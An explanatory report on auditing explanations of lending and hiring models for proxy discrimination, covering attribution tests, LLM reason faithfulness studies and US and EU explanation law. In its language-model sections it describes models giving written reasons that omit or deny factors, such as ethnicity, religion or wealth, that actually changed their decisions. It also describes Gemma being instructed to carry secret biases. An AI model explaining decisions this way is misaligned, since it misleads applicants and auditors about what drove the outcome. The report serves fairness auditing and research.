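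### Checking an explanation against similar cases

Researchers have also built models whose explanations omit a protected attribute that the models use. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE that is meant to expose such explanations. It works as follows:

1. Take the explanation for one case and keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
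2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, each with its own top features, and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

AXE is based on the idea that important features should separate the cases the model accepts from those it rejects. Suppose a model approves anyone with a positive value of one feature and ignores a second, unrelated one. Cases with similar values of the first feature nearly all have the same outcome, so an explanation naming that feature scores about 1. Cases with similar values of the second are split evenly between the two outcomes, so an explanation naming it scores about 0.5. AXE calculates these scores without running the model on invented inputs.

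The four methods explained the diabetes prediction differently, and AXE scored SHAP at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and plain gradients at 0.4. These scores are coarse because they came from five neighbours. AXE also can't show whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against diabetes, because its first step discards the signs.

To test AXE on misleading explanations, Rawal and colleagues used ten altered models for German credit, COMPAS and crime data. Each model based its decisions only on sex or race. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, and each named a single feature: the protected attribute, a decoy or something else. Average AXE scores were between 0.955 and 1.000 for explanations that named the protected attribute, and between 0.680 and 0.765 for those that named a decoy. They also tested two older measures, which are based on how the output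 changes when features are altered. One ranked the explanations correctly for seven of the ten models, and the other for three.

The reported success rate of 100% means the correct explanations had a higher average score than the false ones for all ten models. It isn't the share of individual false explanations that AXE caught, and there is no cut-off score below which an auditor should reject an explanation. The setting also favoured AXE, because one feature determined every decision and the correct explanation was always among the candidates.

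The experiment didn't compare a feature the model uses with another that is closely correlated with it, which is the comparison that matters most for proxies. We can work out how AXE would score the two. Suppose a lender approves everyone from one neighbourhood and refuses everyone from another of equal size. One ethnic group makes up 90% of the first neighbourhood, and a second group makes up 90% of the other. An explanation that names postcode scores 1, and one that names ethnicity, which the lender ignores, scores about 0.9, because most people in each group get the same decision. That is well above any of the decoys. AXE still scores the correct explanation higher, but only because 10% of applicants live in the neighbourhood where their ethnic group is the minority. If there were no such applicants, the two explanations would score the same.

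AXE can even score a feature that the model ignores above the features that it uses. Take the model that gives one point to anyone who left Hill School before 2000 or Lake School afterwards, which means every man and no woman. Suppose it approves everyone with a point, and also receives sex as an input but ignores it. When each explanation names one feature, sex scores 1, while school and leaving period score about 0.5 each.

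This follows from AXE's inputs, which are the cases, the model's outputs and the explanations. If two models agree on every case in the data, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if one uses race and the other uses a perfect proxy. Rawal and colleagues write in a 2026 version of the paper that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes to make predictions. AXE can show that a protected attribute predicts the decisions, which is a good reason to investigate, but protected attributes also predict the decisions of many models that never receive them.

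### An audit that depends on the random seed

Auditors sometimes compare the importance of a suspected proxy with that of another feature and flag the proxy if it ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues prove that no complete ranking can be both stable and faithful to every retrained model, and they derive a corollary about such audits. If the two features are strongly correlated, and the average difference in their importance is small compared with the variation between retrained models, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy about half the time. Audits of two separately trained models therefore disagree about half the time.

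The second condition excludes many pairs. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, retraining reversed the order of two features with equal effects 53% of the time. The rate fell to 19% when the effects differed by 0.1 and to zero when they differed by 0.2. In the paper's lending example, postcode and income have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, so their order is essentially random only if the two matter almost equally.

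Caraker and colleagues say the conclusion of such an audit depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". But changing the seed can change the reliance, as it did with income and bank deposits. If income and the postcode index were almost equal for nearly everyone, one seed could give 1.2 × income + 0.8 × postcode and another 0.8 × income + 1.2 × postcode. An auditor who flags postcode when it outranks income would clear the first model and flag the second, and would be right about the order in both. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model.

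The same objection applies to its calculation that an audit of proxies for three protected attributes would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the correct answer is the same for all the retrained models and that errors are independent.

The corollary does matter when an auditor draws conclusions about a model other than the one examined, for example because the lender retrains every month or the auditor has to train a substitute. *FairLint-DL* trains its own network and warns that the bias found in it may differ from the bias in the lender's model. Because training is random, a lender could also keep retraining until a model passes. If each trained model has an even chance of passing by ranking postcode below income, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one passes.

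Ranking is a poor criterion. Both models use postcode. Raising the postcode index by one point adds 0.8 to the score in the first model and 1.2 in the second, so an auditor who objects to any effect above 0.5 would flag both.

### Changing the feature directly

An auditor with access to the model can test the effect of postcode by changing it. Raising the refused applicant's postcode index from −0.8 to the average of 0 changes the score from −2.2 to −1.4, so the lender would still refuse. Approval would require an index of at least 1.4. If all three inputs vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1, only about 8% of applicants have an index that high. The auditor could not learn this from the contribution of −0.8 alone, because it measures postcode's effect on the score, not on the decision.

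The auditor can measure the postcode's influence across all applicants, using Datta and colleagues' definition, by swapping in postcodes from randomly chosen applicants. Under the same assumptions, this changes about 19% of decisions, and 1,000 swaps are enough to estimate that figure to within about 2.4 percentage points. The method also settles the case of the two neighbourhoods, because editing the neighbourhood reverses the decision while editing the ethnicity has no effect.

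Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct queries can succeed where SHAP can't, provided that the question is precise. The auditor has to specify how far the feature may move, δ, and the smallest change in the score that counts, ε. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of change in the feature, a test with n randomly chosen queries raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

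$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

even for the model on which it does worst. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. Ten features that can move together require roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore cheap for a single suspect and expensive for an unknown combination. An attribution can still help by suggesting which features to test first.

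Edited applications can be as unrealistic as the altered inputs in faithfulness tests. Using only postcodes that occur among otherwise similar applicants reduces this problem but allows fewer comparisons. Holding income fixed also leaves out the indirect effects that the causal definition of proxy discrimination includes.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides the inputs in job applications into proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes only the proxies to see whether the decision changes. In its evaluation, the size of the attributions alone did not identify the decisions that changed. Someone has to decide which inputs are proxies first, because changing the inputs can't establish that. Changing the postcode can show that the decision depends on it, but the auditor needs population data to show that postcode tracks ethnicity, and a further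 argument to show that using it is unjustified.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) builds that argument into the explanation. It starts from *aptitude*, a property that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership, such as the ability to repay. A mapping matches people of equal aptitude across groups, and the method uses this background knowledge to identify features that act as unjustified proxies in a particular decision. The paper illustrates the method with the German credit data. Which features count as unjustified proxies depends on the mapping. If the refused applicant's ability to repay matches that of someone in the other group with a better postcode, the deduction for postcode looks unjustified. But the lender will dispute the match if it can show that people in low-index postcodes repay less often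 even with the same income and debt.

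## Written reasons given by language models

Suppose the lender replaces the loan formula with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a decision with a reason. The model refuses the applicant "because the income is low for this level of debt". This reason implies that income and debt influenced the decision and, because it omits the postcode, that the postcode didn't. An auditor can test both claims, even though the reason contains no number for postcode to look up. To test the second, the auditor changes the postcode, runs the model many times on both versions of the application, and compares the change in the decisions with how often the written reasons cite the postcode.

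In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call a written reason *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer and *unsound* if it cites something that had no influence. Incompleteness is the bigger worry with protected attributes, because people reading a refusal have no cause to challenge a factor it doesn't mention. Research on this problem goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can rely on social stereotypes and then give other reasons for their answers.

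### Comparing effects with citations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. They work with *concepts*, which are pieces of information in a question, such as the candidates' ages. A second language model lists the concepts and edits the question so that one of them disappears or takes another value while the rest stays the same. The *causal concept effect* is the resulting change in the answers:

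$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers to question x, and the other distribution is of its answers after concept C in the question changes from c to c′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The formula averages D over ℂ′, the set of alternative values of C.

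The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer most.

In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 54-year-old 26% of the time. When they swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. By their measure, gender had an effect of 0.42. The explanations cited traits or skills about 84% of the time and age in well over half of cases, but never gender.

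Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the model had to say who was "generally incompetent". The table shows each concept's effect, followed by how often the explanations cited it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
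| The event | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models' explanations attributed this to the question's ambiguity. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was hardly less ambiguous, so ambiguity can't be the full explanation. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could be prejudiced, also influenced the answers. If so, the unmentioned influence made GPT-4o's answer better, but its explanations were still incomplete. They were also unsound, since they always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers.

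The single faithfulness score can be misleading. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though wealth clearly affected its answers and its explanations almost never mentioned it. It scored well because the concept it always cited had a slightly larger effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three effects are equal to two decimal places, so the effects have almost no variation for the citations to correlate with, and the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00. The separate effects and citation rates are more useful to an auditor than the correlation between them.

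Across 30 such questions, with 50 responses to each version, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported results for newer models on 100 questions from the same benchmark. Using a slightly different measure of effect, they found a faithfulness of 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.73 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.62 for Gemma-4-12B. When another model predicted the answers to edited questions, the explanations closed 1%, 5% and 10% of the gap to perfect prediction, compared with the 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues reported for their 18 models. Written reasons may be less informative for questions that invite social stereotypes than for other questions.

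### Searching for factors that the reasons leave out

A lender with thousands of applications wants to know which factors its model relies on without citing them, including factors that nobody thought to suspect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search. They define an *unverbalised bias* as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as a justification. ("Bias" here means only a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.) The search has five steps:

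1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might affect decisions, such as religious affiliation.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. McNemar's test checks whether the decisions that flip do so more often in one direction than in the other.
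5. A further language model reads the reasons for the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of them cite the concept, it does not count as unverbalised.

McNemar's test ignores every pair with the same decision on both versions. If b pairs flip in favour of the concept and c pairs flip against it, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the concept has no effect, flips in either direction are equally likely and z rarely falls outside the range from −2 to 2. Arcuschin and colleagues required much larger values because they tested dozens of concepts for each model.

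The study examined seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models made decisions about 1,336 realistic résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

Across the 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing the loan and as a minor concern when approving it. In another pair, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model called this income suspiciously high and refused the loan when the application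 described him as Caucasian, but called it strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American.

The next table shows how many of the seven models had an unverbalised bias in each direction. No model had such a bias favouring men or a majority group.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring an ethnic or religious minority |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 |
| Loans | 5 | 2 |
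| Admissions | 3 | 4 |

The biases found had effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice against women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for this. They count 43 results in these directions, but many come from testing the same model with slightly different versions of the same concept, so the agreement is less striking than it would be among 43 independent results.

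A model missing from a row may still have the bias but mention it in its reasons. In the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in 67.5% of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any bias in the table. The model cited good English in 79% of its reasons, so the bias did not count as unverbalised. In the loan task, three models favoured good English by 2 to 5 points and rarely mentioned it.

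The definition counts a concept as cited even when the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok, for example, sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan. If a model writes that religion is irrelevant while religion changes its decisions, the reason is more misleading than one that doesn't mention religion, yet the procedure would drop religion from the list of unverbalised biases. An auditor should count denials separately.

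Arcuschin and colleagues found three unverbalised biases in the loan task in each of two models: QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model without the extra reasoning training. In earlier work by Chua and Evans, however, reasoning models acknowledged planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A planted hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" is probably much easier for a model to report than a faint preference for one kind of name.

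### Names, languages and writing style

A language model receives far more potential proxies than the loan formula, because almost any wording can carry information about the writer. Names are the most obvious proxies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on applications with names, affiliations and languages typical of different groups. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 8% for the White versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Deleting the question about ethnicity from an application form therefore achieves little if the rest of the text remains.

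Karvonen and Marks (2025) chose attributes to test by hand and found hiring biases on the same résumés that Arcuschin and colleagues later used. According to Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects, about 3 to 5 points. One reason may be that the models it tested reasoned in writing before deciding, which Karvonen and Marks found to reduce the bias. Another is that the search excludes effects openly cited in the models' reasoning, which are often the largest.

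*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés. It traced the preference to the gender that the models inferred from names. Instructing the models to be fair did not remove the preference.

The direction of the bias can reverse when the model's task is something other than deciding whom to interview. Keita and colleagues had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior one. In all ten combinations, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. An employer that audits only its interview decisions could therefore miss a bias against women in the salaries its model suggests.

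The models also wrote a short recommendation for each candidate. Those for women contained more words about warmth and fewer about agency, but most of this difference came from the models repeating what they had read rather than from stereotyping of their own. The researchers had added words such as "empathetic" to the female versions and "decisive" to the male ones, and the difference shrank sharply when they excluded these words from the count.

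Dialect and writing style can also influence a model's decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. In the loan task of Arcuschin and colleagues, the two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more applications in flawless English than in English with frequent errors. The Gemma models also favored formal language over casual language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Errors and informality may be related to national origin or education, but the study didn't measure how strongly, and an auditor would need that evidence as well to establish proxy use.

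Fluent Spanish is harder to classify because it is also a skill. Adding it to a résumé raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. To find out whether the model was rewarding language skills or reacting to perceived ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages on 200 résumés with four other models:

| Language added | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
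|---|---|
| Spanish | +3.5 to +5.0 |
| Mandarin | 0.0 to +5.5 |
| French | −0.5 to +2.0 |
| German | −2.5 to +1.0 |

They read this as a sign that ethnicity plays a part, because Spanish and Mandarin are more closely associated with minorities in the United States. The evidence is weak. None of the four languages passed the full procedure, and the comparison didn't include QwQ-32B. A model that rated languages only by their usefulness to an American employer would also rate Spanish above French or German.

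### Chance flips, flawed edits and the judging models

In the automated search, each model decided only once on each version, with random sampling on, so some decisions would have flipped even if the two versions had been identical. Across 1,490 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority ethnicity by 6.0 percentage points. The reported p-value implies that about 150 decisions flipped, around 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against it. If the 30 were due to chance, about 30 of the 120 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips that ethnicity explains.

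The overall effect is still very clear, but the janitor's case could be one of the chance flips. An auditor drawing conclusions about one applicant has to run both versions many times, as Matton and colleagues did.

Chance flips also lower the measured citation rate, because a model has no reason to cite religion when religion didn't cause the flip. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the religion flips could be due to chance. If so, and if all the citations came from the remaining flips, Claude Sonnet 4's citation rate when religion mattered would be more than double the measured 12.4%, and so near or above the 30% threshold. The correction makes little difference for ethnicity, which the model cited in only 1.7% of flipped cases.

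The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for 52 biases, and 17 of them include zero. This seems to contradict the claim that all 52 are statistically significant. The likely reason is that Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. For minority ethnicity, the published interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points. A calculation that accounts for the pairing, based on the estimated flips, gives about 4.4 to 7.6 points.

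A separate problem is that Arcuschin and colleagues' method tends to exaggerate effect sizes, because it keeps only the results that pass a strict threshold and stops a test early when the evidence looks strong. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. Excluding those cases probably caused them to miss some biases, but it doesn't make the effect sizes they reported lower bounds.

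The edits can also change more than they should. The casual version of one vacation loan application said that the applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal version said that the vacation was much needed and would benefit the applicant's family. A lender might reasonably care about that difference, so this pair doesn't isolate tone. In the pair about religion, the edited application combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is unusual enough that a model might react to the combination. A judging model rejected 42% of the proposed concepts because of poor edits, but a concept could still pass if a quarter of its edits were flawed.

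Another judging model, GPT-5-mini, checked whether a reason cited a concept. It agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and in most of its mistakes it marked a citation where the humans found none. Such mistakes make the search miss unverbalised biases rather than report false ones. The 30% threshold matters little, because only about 8% of concepts had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the flipped cases.

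To test the search, the researchers also instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. However, they told the model to always approve one group and reject the other, so the experiment provides little evidence of how reliably the search finds effects as small as 3 points.

### Whether the reasons stay the same

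An applicant who asks the same model twice may get two different reasons. If a share q of a model's explanations cite a concept, two randomly chosen explanations disagree about it with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

In the nurse example, GPT-3.5 cited age 62% of the time, so in 47% of pairs of explanations, one would cite age and the other wouldn't. No pair would differ on gender, because none of the explanations cited it. As with the program that outputs "income" for everyone, the explanations are perfectly stable on this point because they are always incomplete in the same way.

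Luo and colleagues calculated this probability from 30 responses to each question. Averaged over all concepts, it was 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B. Each explanation covers several concepts, so two explanations are more likely to differ on at least one concept than on any particular one. If a question has four concepts and the disagreements are independent, two explanations differ on at least one 38% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 23% of the time for Gemma-4-12B.

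Rewording the application is a separate test. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes *consistency* as whether a model generates consistent explanations for similar cases, and extends the idea to comparisons between models. The clearest evidence on small wording changes is about answers rather than reasons. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) edited multiple-choice questions and had a judging model rate whether each edit should affect the answer. Edits that should have made no difference often changed more than 20% of the answers. The four models tested were from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may change their answers less often.

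If a harmless edit turns a refusal into an approval, the reason has to change too, so the instability is in the decision. A stability test for the reasons themselves would use only pairs with the same decision and compare the concepts each reason cites. Le and colleagues don't report this comparison. Even when the decision stays the same, a changed reason could be accurate, just as a changed attribution could be.

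*From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that asking for an explanation can change the model's answer. A lender that normally asks only for a decision, and requests a reason later for an audit, may get a reason for a decision the model would not have made the first time. The test should use the same prompt as the lender's everyday decisions.

### Making the decision fit the reason

When Luo and colleagues instructed the models to cite exactly the factors that influenced their answers, faithfulness rose by only 0.01 to 0.04, well within the margin of error. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt included a rationale to guide the models, their edits looked more like those a person would choose but changed the decision less often. Anyone can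 check this kind of explanation directly. If the explanation is that the lender's model would have approved the loan with an income of 0.6, the lender can run the model again with that income.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision instead of the explanation. Their method, the *removal wrapper*, takes the model's first explanation, deletes everything from the input that the explanation doesn't cite, and asks the model again. If the lender's model cites only income and debt, the second application contains no postcode, so the new decision can't depend on it. The method reduced the number of influential but uncited concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma-4-12B.

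For Qwen3.5-9B, the number rose from 15 to 16. This model was the least consistent in what it cited, so the wrapper deleted different information each time. An applicant's postcode might then count on one run but not the next, depending on whether the first explanation mentioned it. The wrapper also keeps any proxy that the explanation cites. If the model gives "attended Hill School" and "left before 2000" as its reasons, the second application still reveals that the applicant is a man.

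These are the most recent models in any of the studies above, and all three are small enough for researchers to run themselves. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested much older models. None of the studies covers a flagship model released in the second half of 2026, so a lender that uses one would have to measure that model's effects and citation rates itself.

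## What the law requires an explanation to tell the person affected

The refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, whether the lender used a formula or a language model. The explanation's required contents depend on where the applicant lives and how much of the decision was automated.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the explanation must contain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
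| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | refusals of credit and some unfavourable changes to existing credit | the specific principal reasons | 1970s |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | significant decisions made solely by automated means | meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
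| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| Colorado's amended AI law (US) | decisions that affect customers, such as refusing a loan | the use of AI and all the data it used | 1 January 2027 |

### Principal reasons in US credit

A US lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant about the right to obtain them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every principal reason.

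The lender with the loan formula therefore can't cite a short employment history, which it never scored, and it can't leave postcode out of the notice if postcode was a principal reason. The program that outputs "income" for every refused applicant would break the rules whenever the real reason was debt. A letter written by a language model would also break them if it cited income when the postcode changed the decision.

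But an accurate notice can still tell the applicant very little, because the commentary doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against them. The lender can write only "postcode", without mentioning that the neighbourhood has a low index or that the index may differ between ethnic groups.

In 2022, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, which Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group, describes as part of a wider campaign against the CFPB. The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and the CFPB's 2026 rule on discrimination claims left it in place.

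The commentary lets the lender choose the method and gives two examples. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

The two comparisons can produce different reasons, and so can comparisons with different groups of approved applicants. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason for the low score was the missed payments. When they used people who had passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the main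 reason was the applicant's use of revolving credit.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
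2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Calculate a SHAP value for each factor, with that profile as the reference.
4. Name the k factors with the largest contributions.

Grouping income and bank deposits into one factor, as in the first step, would keep postcode from replacing income as the top factor when the lender adds deposits. Grouping also lets the lender hide some inputs, since a factor called "residential stability" could contain the postcode.

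To see what the procedure treats as a good notice, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it as a measure of faithfulness. For notices with a fixed number of reasons, it picks the notice N that maximises

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here s is the model's score, with higher values counting towards refusal, and D is a randomly chosen group of factors whose values the tester replaces with the reference's. The first term is the resulting drop in the score, and the second is the share of the notice's reasons that are in D. So a notice does well if the score drops most when the tester replaces the values of many of the factors the notice names. Groups with very few factors or nearly all of them are more likely to be chosen.

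The procedure still needs a reference point to compare the applicant with, and Shanklin and colleagues think the law supports one close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving them, and it is meant to educate applicants by showing where they fell short. One of the commentary's two methods also compares applicants with people who barely passed. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference point, but their example uses a profile that is more favourable than 75% of applicants on every input, which is well above the standard.

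The choice matters for the loan formula. Suppose the lender lowers its pass mark from 0 to −1.5, and the three inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. About 73% of applicants now pass, but the applicant who scored −2.2 still fails.

| Reference | Income | Debt | Postcode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.80 | income |
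| Average of applicants at the pass mark | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.55 | postcode |
| Favourable 75th percentile | −2.35 | −1.07 | −1.47 | income |
| Nearest approved application | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.12 | income |

Income is the main reason in three rows, but it isn't a reason at all in the second, because people who barely pass have an average income of −0.5, the same as the applicant's. The commentary describes the comparisons in the first two rows, so a lender may compare the applicant with people near the pass mark but doesn't have to. A lender that gives only one reason can therefore choose whether to mention postcode.

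Being close to the pass mark doesn't make a reference good either. Nair and colleagues also discuss the nearest point to the applicant on the boundary between approval and refusal. For a weighted sum, the contributions measured from that point are always in proportion to the squares of the weights, here 4 to 1 to 1, whatever the applicant's record. An applicant with an above-average income of 0.5, an average postcode and a very high debt of 3 would score −2 and be told that the main reason was income. With this reference, the procedure would give the same result as the program that outputs "income" for everyone.

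The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 to the score for default risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

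Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is at most 6 above the reference, and the applicant's score is 9.5 above it. Without the high use of credit, the score would be 5.5 above the reference and the lender would approve the loan. Removing either of the factors named in the notice would leave the score 6.5 or 7 above, which is still too high. If the figure for use of credit was an error, the applicant has no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't mention that factor.

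Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules don't settle how to rank joint effects. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem in their example because it would name all four factors.

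Whichever ranking a lender uses, a principal reason for a low score may have little to do with the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much information about risk a factor adds to the rest of the record. If people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and the applicant's use of credit raises the estimate to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. But if a model receives the same late payment under two names, neither entry adds anything once the other is known, though both can lower the score. Because the lender has to report what the model scored, its notice could properly list an entry that adds no information about risk.

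### The logic involved in European law

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to a significant, solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on the meaning of this phrase is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

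The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

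For the refused applicant, "you would have received the loan with an income of 0.6" is an explanation of this kind. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because it doesn't mention that the lender used the postcode. The European applicant is entitled to know the postcode was used even if it had only a minor effect, whereas a US lender could leave out a minor factor. But the Court did not require the agency to rank its reasons, so the European applicant may not find out which mattered most.

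Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The Consumer Credit Directive also covers loans for which a person makes the final decision, if the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can request a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. The explanation must cover the "logic and risks" of the automated processing. EU countries implement directives through their own laws, so the details may vary.

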